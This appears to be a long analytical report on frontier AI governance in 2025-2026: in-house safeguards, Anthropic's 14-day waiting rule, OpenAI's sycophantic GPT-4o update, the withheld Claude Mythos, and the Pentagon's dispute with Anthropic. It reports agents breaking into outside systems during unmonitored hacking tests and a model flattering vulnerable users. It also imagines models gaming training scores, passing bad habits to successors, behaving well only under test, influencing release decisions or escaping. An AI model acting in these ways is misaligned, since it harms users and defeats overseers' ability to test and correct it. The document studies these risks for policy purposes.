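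At a briefing in Washington in September, Alan Chan and Sam Manning of GovAI warned that developers' in-house practices were often weaker than their public ones. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Chan as saying that models inside these companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan thought that running models with their cyber safeguards off and doing too little *red teaming* (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) might have contributed to some of the summer's incidents, but he did not name a particular case.

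Both companies have confirmed part of this. According to Gioino, OpenAI acknowledged that it had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and its monitoring missed the agents' behaviour. Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they broke into three organisations' systems.

These incidents are weaker evidence about ordinary research use because they happened during tests of hacking ability, where testers have a good reason to remove safeguards that would hide what a model can do. But they show that a developer's description of its public model can contain little information about how it runs the same model in-house. Chan also called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable", so even a company that keeps good records may struggle to learn what its models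 did.

Outsiders also depend on the developer to report how fast its research is moving. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. It was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was a speedup factor of just under two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

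The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, but Anthropic's safety framework gives it extra duties when AI roughly doubles the speed of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic may have reported its honest best guess, but a company that measures its own progress has a reason to settle doubtful cases in its own favour when a higher figure would bring new duties.

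Competition also limited what METR could tell the public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic cofounder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible and both favor withholding the evidence, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell which mattered more.

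### Too short, unverifiable or self-serving

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks 14 days is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude come between the start of full recursive self-improvement and Anthropic's loss of control. Six 14-day waits total 84 days. He calls this figure optimistic because it assumes that six generations remain and no progress happens during the waits. Anthropic can keep working with its older models, so the true delay would be shorter.

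His deeper objection is that Amodei makes the longer wait depend on what rivals do. Häggström believes that a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that outcome. He supports a proposal called SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", under which a company would stop even if its rivals did not. People who think rivals would take over will find this less persuasive. In Gan's model, a near-halt by one of three developers achieves about a quarter of the safety benefit of a common rule. Even if rivals would take over from a company that stopped, Anthropic could wait 30 days without stopping, and by Häggström's argument, Amodei should explain why it does not.

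Brivael Le Pogam, cofounder of the AI video company Argil, objects from the opposite side. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argues that rules for frontier developers let established companies with "armies of lawyers" shape the law and keep others out. He also complains that Amodei, who says much about controlling AI, never mentions controlling the officials who could halt it.

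Le Pogam's first criticism fits audits and paperwork better than it fits a waiting period. Audits cost a small company proportionally more, whereas a wait most hinders the company with the strongest new model and the most research for it to do. Anthropic could still benefit if the law slowed a rival that was gaining on it. His worry about officials is stronger, because an agency that can extend the wait substantially could favour one company or give in to political pressure. A law could reduce that danger by requiring the agency to publish its reasons and allowing appeals.

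Others say the rule will leave Anthropic behind. Freedom Bunker quotes a reaction contrasting Amodei's appeal for a law with Google's progress. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Those releases came before Anthropic's announcement, so they can't show how Google responded to it, but Google's pace is a reason Anthropic's managers might hesitate to wait much longer alone.

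The doubts about verification are harder to answer. Nobody outside Anthropic can see when it finishes training a model or what its staff then do with it, and METR's November report shows how much the company may remove before publication. An evaluator could still report whether Anthropic kept to the 14 days while keeping the company's methods confidential. The promise would be much easier to believe if a short statement after each model gave the dates when training ended and capability research began, along with any exceptions.

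### What a short wait can do

Amodei defends the waiting period mainly by arguing that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. Without a delay, a developer could put a new model in charge of experiments within hours, before anyone had looked closely at how it behaves. If the model had learned to cheat during training, it might write faulty scoring programs or choose bad data for the next model, which could then learn the same habit. Two weeks gives staff a chance to notice the cheating before the model is used in research.

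This protection matters more as research speeds up. When a model generation takes six months, 14 days is a small part of the cycle, but if AI ever cut the cycle to a month, the same wait would take up almost half of it. The wait has this larger effect only if older models can't do most of the research in the meantime, which becomes less likely as those models improve.

For now, the larger benefit of the waiting period may be the experience Anthropic gains from running it. Anthropic has to decide which models count, when training has ended and which research is exempt, and lawmakers will face the same questions if they write a waiting period into law. Anthropic may find, for instance, that engineers can't separate capability work from routine maintenance, or that two weeks is too short for its own tests. Other developers could use those lessons even if they distrust Anthropic's motives, but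 only if Anthropic publishes the difficult cases along with the number of days it waited.

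## Release: ChatGPT updates made in a hurry and Claude Mythos held back

Outsiders can rarely see when a company starts using a new model in-house, but rivals, investors and reporters notice when it goes on sale. In 2025 OpenAI twice released ChatGPT models despite doubts among some of its staff. In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public while a few large companies used it to fix their software.

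### The update that flattered users

OpenAI often changes the models in ChatGPT without renaming them. It launched GPT-4o in May 2024 after compressed testing, then made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the following year. The update it finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o noticeably more *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists some of the worst replies, including one that praised a user who had stopped taking medication.

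OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several *reward signals*, which measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, the company added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

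A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 on the main signal and 9 on user approval. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and user approval for 20%, the honest answer has the higher total, 7.4 to 6.6. If each counts for half, the flattering answer has the higher total, 7.5 to 6.5, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

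OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the launch. The update did well on automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The company also ran an *A/B test*, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users liked the update, but some of the expert staff who tried the model by hand reported that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than this vague objection and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

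The objection may have been more specific than OpenAI suggested. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Users preferred the answers from the version that won the A/B test, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH went too far in prolonging conversations and praising the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy.

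An A/B test is a poor way to find this kind of harm because it measures the average reaction over a short time. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a test on 10,000 people would include about seven such users. Even if flattery made all seven worse, the average would hardly change, and some of them might give the flattering replies a thumbs-up.

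Users complained, and by Sunday, two days after the rollout, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. Altman acknowledged that the previous version was also too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

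Withdrawing HH embarrassed OpenAI but did it little other harm, while users risked more serious harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, nine of whom were hospitalised and three of whom died. These cases span a much longer period than the few days when HH was in use, and they can't establish how much the chatbot contributed to each crisis.

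OpenAI then changed its launch rules, promising to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a harmful personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was its testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy, planned a trial phase for volunteers, and said it would announce small updates and their known limitations. Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

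### Engagement or rivalry

The pursuit of engagement explains the April update better than pressure from rivals does. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. None of the accounts describes a competitor's launch that HH had to beat. By then the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure for Nick Turley, who was overseeing the update, and a company would want its customers to return even if it had no competitors.

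Rivalry may still have influenced what OpenAI chose to measure. Sam Schechner and colleagues at the Wall Street Journal write that the company paid close attention to LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer (reposted by Low, 2025, in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*). Before GPT-4o's launch, versions trained heavily on users' preferences were not much better at science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena. Engineers kept using this training method for later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

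Competition can therefore affect how a developer trains a model even if it doesn't change the launch date. If models rank higher on a public leaderboard when people enjoy their answers, developers competing for the top spot have a reason to train for enjoyment. This can lead to models that flatter people, even if nobody tells staff to make them do so.

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees. He wrote that the newer, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

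### What the "code red" reordered

In November Google released Gemini 3, which overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena. Altman declared a "code red" on 1 December. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, including advertising and autonomous agents. According to Schechner and colleagues, he wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks.

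In his memo, Altman called for improving ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should lead the LM Arena ranking. He was asking for more user feedback seven months after it had helped to spoil the April update, and he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects. A spokeswoman said OpenAI balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

Mark Chen said OpenAI's leaders had declared several code reds before this one, whenever they wanted staff to concentrate on one goal, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). Fortune (2025) notes that Google had declared its own three years earlier in response to ChatGPT. Altman's order also delayed some of OpenAI's work, including agents, which can do more damage than a chatbot because they act on their own. The delay may have reduced one risk while the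 rush to improve ChatGPT increased another.

### The early release of GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo and less than a month after GPT-5.1. Fidji Simo, who ran its products, told reporters that the code red had helped but was not the reason the model was coming out that week. She said the model had been "in the works for a while". Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reports that test customers had been using it for several weeks, so OpenAI must have had a working version before Altman sent his memo. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reports that executives denied the model was a response to Gemini 3.

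OpenAI may have brought the release of GPT-5.2 forward, though it clearly did not build the model in ten days. BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week* summarises a report in The Verge that the company had planned to release the model later in December and moved the date because of competitors. Simo's statement contradicts this. Schechner and colleagues report that some employees asked for more time to improve the model and executives overruled them, so managers considered a later date and rejected it.

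The employees' request doesn't show that the release was unsafe. They may have wanted a more useful model, and nobody has reported that OpenAI skipped a test for dangerous abilities. Platformer reports that the system card described better answers to prompts about suicide, self-harm and mental health. OpenAI ran those tests itself, but the results are still some evidence that it didn't neglect the problems of the spring.

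Altman later said OpenAI had "screwed up" GPT-5.2's writing because it had put coding and reasoning first, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He blamed how OpenAI had allocated its resources, not the release date. A few more weeks might have helped, but only if staff had used them to improve the model's writing.

OpenAI gained little obvious advantage from the early date. ChatGPT missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and the company missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 as Anthropic gained ground among programmers and businesses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). But GPT-5.2 launched less than three weeks before the deadline for the user target, so it had little time to affect the number of users. OpenAI might also have done worse if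 it had waited.

### Who could use Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which it called its most capable model to date, but it did not release the model to the public. It gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a coalition to protect important software. They included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic's competitor Google.

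Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos because it was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing* (Romero, 2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, and the partners were supposed to find and repair flaws in their own systems before then.

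Romero compares this with 2019, when OpenAI feared people would use GPT-2, an early language model, for propaganda and withheld it for six months before releasing it. He argues that OpenAI was cautious because it did not know what GPT-2 could do, whereas Anthropic had specific evidence about Mythos.

Anthropic also had commercial reasons to limit access. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is good publicity. Mythos was larger than Anthropic's other models, and larger models generally cost more to run, so a company short of chips would lose less by keeping it from most customers. These reasons don't disprove the security concern, but the delay may have cost Anthropic less than it seemed to.

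The limits on access were imperfect as well. An unauthorised group reached the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

Amodei has said that Anthropic finished training a model of this class by February and released it to the public in June, once it had better safeguards. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post the AI Futures Project wrote four months after Anthropic began using Mythos in-house, treats Mythos as still withheld, so Amodei seems to be counting Claude Fable 5, a model related to Mythos whose system card Anthropic published on 9 June. According to the post, the US government then used export controls to delay Fable and restricted the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so some of the waiting that summer was not voluntary.

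### How much of a lead Anthropic gave up

Amodei described the decision in October 2026 after Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, accused Anthropic of caring mainly about winning the race to superintelligence. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) that he replied with a list of nine decisions that had cost the company money. He wrote that holding back Mythos had probably used up a considerable part of a several-month lead. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei also mentioned refusing customers controlled from China.

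The size of that lead is hard to check. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz discusses an attempt by the writer Ramez Naam to convert Anthropic's internal scores to Epoch AI's index. Naam found that Mythos was only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models. Ryan Greenblatt doubted that this comparison was meaningful. Mowshowitz thought it was, but pointed out that Claude models had usually scored well below OpenAI's, so catching up was a large jump for Anthropic.

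Later in April, while Anthropic was holding back Claude Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. It scored five points higher on Epoch AI's index than the best model Anthropic was selling, a gap equal to about four months of progress. This gave customers who wanted the highest-scoring model a reason to choose OpenAI, even though Anthropic already had a stronger model in Mythos than the ones it sold.

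GPT-5.5 Pro came out about two months after Anthropic began using Mythos in-house. If the two models were about equally capable, Anthropic could have released its model about two months before OpenAI, which is less than the "several" months Amodei claimed. OpenAI may have had its own model in-house for part of that time, so the gap in research may have been even smaller. Amodei's claim is plausible if he meant particular skills, such as finding flaws in software, where Mythos may have led by more than a general index would suggest.

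Anthropic could afford to wait because its other models were selling well. The reports of OpenAI's missed sales targets came out on 27 April, in the middle of the wait, and named Anthropic as the company that had gained. OpenAI was in a similar position when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that September. Anthropic may still have lost sales by waiting, even if its revenue was growing, but it has not published an estimate of how much more Mythos would have earned.

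### The first Claude and Gemini 4 Argon

Anthropic had held back a model once before. In 2022, it had an early version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Amodei said the company delayed the release by about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. He spoke of "real commercial consequences". In 2026, he said Anthropic had probably "ceded the lead on consumer AI", according to NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT*.

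ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 and Claude in March 2023. If the delay ended when Claude was released, more than half of the six months came after the race had begun. Fear of starting a race can't explain that part of the delay, although the safety concerns could. Even if it had been released first, Claude might not have become as popular as ChatGPT, whose success surprised the whole industry, including OpenAI.

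Anthropic's wait did little to restrain other developers. Amodei thinks it probably gave the world a few extra months, but OpenAI still released a chatbot. Anthropic had not announced that it was waiting, so OpenAI could not respond. With Mythos, Anthropic said publicly that it was holding the model back and why, which at least made it possible for rivals to do the same.

OpenAI and Google later limited access too. OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra but reserved its full cyber abilities for a small group, and Google at first gave Gemini 4 Argon only to selected users. Google released other Gemini 4 models about two weeks later, so customers waited much less time for the new generation than for a model like Mythos.

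These arrangements protect the public to different degrees. A few weeks of early access let a developer find faults in real use but give software makers little time to repair thousands of flaws. OpenAI's approach with Astra lets it earn money from the model immediately, which makes the approach easier to sustain under competition, but the protection depends on filters that attackers can try to get around. Anthropic's approach with Mythos was the most cautious towards the public, but it was also the most expensive for the company and gave the fewest users access to the strongest model.

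### The case against delaying public release

A developer can use a model internally while keeping it from the public. Anthropic began using Mythos in-house on 24 February, six weeks before it announced Project Glasswing. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that such a delay could increase the danger, and recommends against it unless the company also slows development and internal use.

The argument starts from recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. A model with harmful goals can pass them on to its successor, which can do the same. By the time a company considers whether to release a model that could take over the world, the decisive mistake may have been made several generations earlier, so a test before public release would come too late to prevent it.

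While a company holds a model back, the public falls further behind. At the recent pace of progress, a four-month delay leaves outsiders almost five points behind on Epoch AI's index, and the gap grows to about nine points if AI doubles the company's rate of progress. Voters and officials then make decisions about AI without having seen what it can do. Safety researchers outside the company can't study the strongest models or use them in their own work, and a few executives control AI capabilities that nobody else has. Giving selected partners access only partly solves these problems.

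The post's author also considers how a delay affects other risks:

| Risk | Effect of delaying release | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal misuse in the next weeks or months | Probably lower | Fewer attackers have the model |
| Misuse over the next one to five years | Unclear | Fewer people learn about the danger or build defences |
| Misuse of technology that a future superintelligence invents | Probably higher | Society gets less practice with powerful AI |
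| Power in the hands of a small group | Higher | Only insiders have the best models |
| Faster research by rivals | Lower | They can't use the model or train on its answers |

The author concedes that the last row may contain the strongest objection to early release, because faster research by rivals reduces the leader's advantage and brings more powerful AI sooner. A developer can try to block the use of its model for advanced AI research, but no block will be perfect. Delaying public release might also be a first step towards limits on internal use, so it could do good even if its direct effects were harmful.

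The author doubts that companies would always hold back a dangerous model. A very capable model could behave well during tests, influence the people deciding about its release, or escape. Competition would also push the company to sell such a useful model. These are predictions about future models. The author thinks Mythos itself posed little risk of a global catastrophe, and therefore tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released it soon after training it.

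The argument assumes that AI does a large part of the research, so it is weaker for present models than for future ones. Anthropic credited its human researchers with the advances that led to Mythos. But the company had Mythos available internally while it built the unreleased models that account for much of the acceleration METR found. This suggests that Mythos may have contributed to the acceleration, though METR did not measure how much.

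### Why defenders need time

Anthropic justified waiting by pointing to a more immediate danger. After someone finds a flaw in software, the software's maker has to write and test a fix, and users then have to install it. An attacker needs only one flaw that somebody has not yet fixed. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone at once without reliable safeguards, attackers could have started using it immediately, while defenders still had months of work to do.

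Suppose a model finds 1,000 serious flaws in a company's software, and the company's engineers can repair 60 a week. Repairing them all would take almost 17 weeks. If a rival AI developer releases an equally capable model without safeguards after eight weeks, the engineers will have repaired 480 flaws and left 520 open.

The value of delaying a release depends on how far ahead the developer is. If Anthropic was several months ahead, holding back Mythos gave its partners several months of protection but sacrificed a valuable commercial advantage. Both the protection and the sacrifice may have been small if Naam is right that Anthropic's lead was small. Amodei maintains that the extra time helped many companies strengthen their systems.

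A limited release also leaves out many defenders. Hospitals, small businesses and volunteers who maintain free software face the same attacks as Apple and Microsoft, though they benefit when large companies repair software that everyone uses. A public release would let them search their own systems for flaws. Whether that is worth the risk depends on the type of attack. The AI Futures Project post suggests that defence is probably harder in biology than in computing, but that developers can make a model refuse dangerous biological requests with less inconvenience to defenders. Biology may have no equivalent of a software repair sent out within a few months.

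The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Defenders need time before attackers get access to the model, but they do not need Anthropic to use it to develop its next model. A company could give a new model to defenders and outside evaluators first and postpone its own capability research until they had finished. In a close race, a company would find this harder to accept than a delay in sales alone, because it would lose technical progress as well as income. If Anthropic's 14-day rule had existed in February, it would have covered only the first two of the 15 weeks between the start of internal use and the system card for Fable 5.

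## Government as customer and regulator: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments buy and regulate AI models, and in 2026 the American government clashed with Anthropic as both customer and regulator. In February the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to make the company drop two limits on the military's use of Claude. In June the White House took two of Anthropic's newest models out of use because it thought one of them had a weak safeguard.

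### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms of use were looser for the military than for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

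In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a similar clause for all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) argued that today's models are too unreliable for such weapons and that mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had also told the Pentagon that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. For instance, an agency that buys commercial data on millions of people could use a model to assemble a profile of each of them.

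Both limits existed only as written terms, because Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label normally reserved for suppliers tied to foreign adversaries. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats conflict, because one implies that the company is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential to it.

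Anthropic's rewritten safety framework, which dropped the old promise to pause, took effect on the day of that meeting. So in the same week, Anthropic withdrew one commitment because rivals might not match it and kept another even though Hegseth had said rivals would not match it. This may be because a long pause could have ended Anthropic's place among the frontier developers, while the Pentagon was one of many customers.

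Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. Hours later, Axios reports, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks.

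The formal letter, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. According to Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, it covered only the use of Claude in work done directly under Pentagon contracts. That morning, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, was still sending Amodei draft contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

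### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two limits as Anthropic and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's. But the contract language it published is less absolute than its list of limits.

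| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful uses except two | All lawful purposes, within the limits below |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control |
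| Other decisions | No separate limit | No high-stakes decisions where law or policy requires human approval |
| Enforcement | Contract only | Contract, screening software run by OpenAI, and cleared OpenAI staff |

OpenAI's weapons clause depends on rules that the government writes. If no law or policy requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause does not forbid using the model to direct it. OpenAI answers that its contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed. It also says that it supplies its models only through the cloud, and that a fully autonomous weapon would need to run one on board. That last claim seems right for a drone that loses contact with its base, but a weapon with a reliable connection might not need its own copy of the model.

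After the announcement, OpenAI strengthened the surveillance terms. On 2 March it added the ban on tracking Americans with purchased data and an assurance that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. These changes address much of Amodei's objection, but the new clause covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, and he had also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

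OpenAI has better means of enforcement because it can run and update *classifiers*, programs that screen requests and answers, and its staff can watch for misuse. Anthropic had firmer prohibitions but had to trust the military to obey them. OpenAI's arrangement protects people better only if the company would block a use that Pentagon lawyers considered legal, and outsiders can't check whether it would because the network is classified. In a leaked staff memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone.

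### The government's case

The Pentagon mainly argues that elected officials and the law should decide how the country fights, and that a supplier should have no veto. WFMD reports that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, a ban on both would have restricted the military little, but officials could still object to a contract that let a company decide how the ban applied in unclear cases.

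Michael told the court that, at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. That requirement would be a serious drawback in combat. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei confirmed that the company did not object to it. Commanders would have even more trouble planning if every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses.

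These are good reasons to buy from someone else. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any vendor, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. But the same reasons are weaker grounds for a designation that also stops other companies from using Claude in their military work. Michael had justified the designation partly by claiming that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the government later conceded that Anthropic had no access to the model once the military had installed it. OpenAI keeps more control under its agreement, because it runs the screening software. The Pentagon therefore seems to have objected more to Anthropic's terms, or to its public criticism, than to a supplier having control.

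### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to challenge him in two courts. In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. She also found that the law in her case covered sabotage by an adversary, and that nobody had shown such sabotage.

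The federal appeals court in Washington had been more cautious. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference with the military during a war with Iran. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary and authorised. This law also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this need not be malicious. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds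 Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether the same reasoning would let the government blacklist a logistics contractor that refused to send employees into a war zone without enough protection. OpenAI also builds restrictions into what it supplies. If the ruling stands, any developer takes a greater risk by limiting military use on its own, which lowers the *b* in Askell and colleagues' formula.

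On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work, but the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

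### What a refusal achieves when rivals can step in

The Pentagon could replace Claude, but not quickly. In June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by 11 September the Pentagon expected to meet that October date. October is about seven months after the refusal. In the meantime the military used Claude in the Iran war, according to *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), which cites CNBC.

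One company's refusal permanently prevents a harmful use only if every other capable supplier also refuses. Suppose one company has refused and three others could do the work, each with an independent 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all three refuse is 0.8³, or 51%. If the first company's public stand raises each supplier's chance of refusing to 90%, the chance that all three refuse rises to 0.9³, or 73%. A refusal can therefore matter even when the customer has other suppliers, provided that it makes them more likely to refuse too.

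OpenAI's actions show signs of such influence. It published its limits the day after its deal, asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer and opposed the designation of Anthropic. It tightened its surveillance clause within three days, while critics were attacking the agreement. OpenAI doesn't credit Anthropic for any of this, but it would probably have faced fewer questions about surveillance if Anthropic had quietly signed. In July, OpenAI restated its three limits in a set of national security principles, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

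The government also found one Anthropic model hard to replace, and a customer can't punish a supplier as easily when rivals don't sell something just as good. In April, weeks after the designation, White House officials held talks with Amodei about working together on Claude Mythos, and news reports cited by Lin indicated that the NSA had begun using it. Michael later called Mythos "a separate national security moment".

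Anthropic's direct loss was small. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.15% of the company's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, although Anthropic was much smaller when it refused. The indirect loss may be larger, because contractors also had to stop using Claude in military work. Anthropic claims that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, and each billion would equal about 1.5% of the same annualized revenue. No court has confirmed Anthropic's estimate, and the company has reason to make it high because it is seeking relief.

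Anthropic also gained support. Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days, and employees of OpenAI and Google backed the company in a court brief. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists that brief alongside others from former judges and retired military officers. Despite the dispute, Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it sold shares in November. A smaller developer that depended on military contracts might not have survived the same treatment.

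### The export restrictions of June 2026

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Mowshowitz in thezvi's *AI #173*, the White House imposed export controls on 12 June that shut both models down. Export controls limit which foreign countries and people may receive a technology, and in AI, Washington has mostly applied them to advanced chips. Americans can lose access to a model too if its developer can't tell which users are foreign. Anthropic soon gave itself the right to check users' identities, which Mowshowitz interprets as preparation for the new controls.

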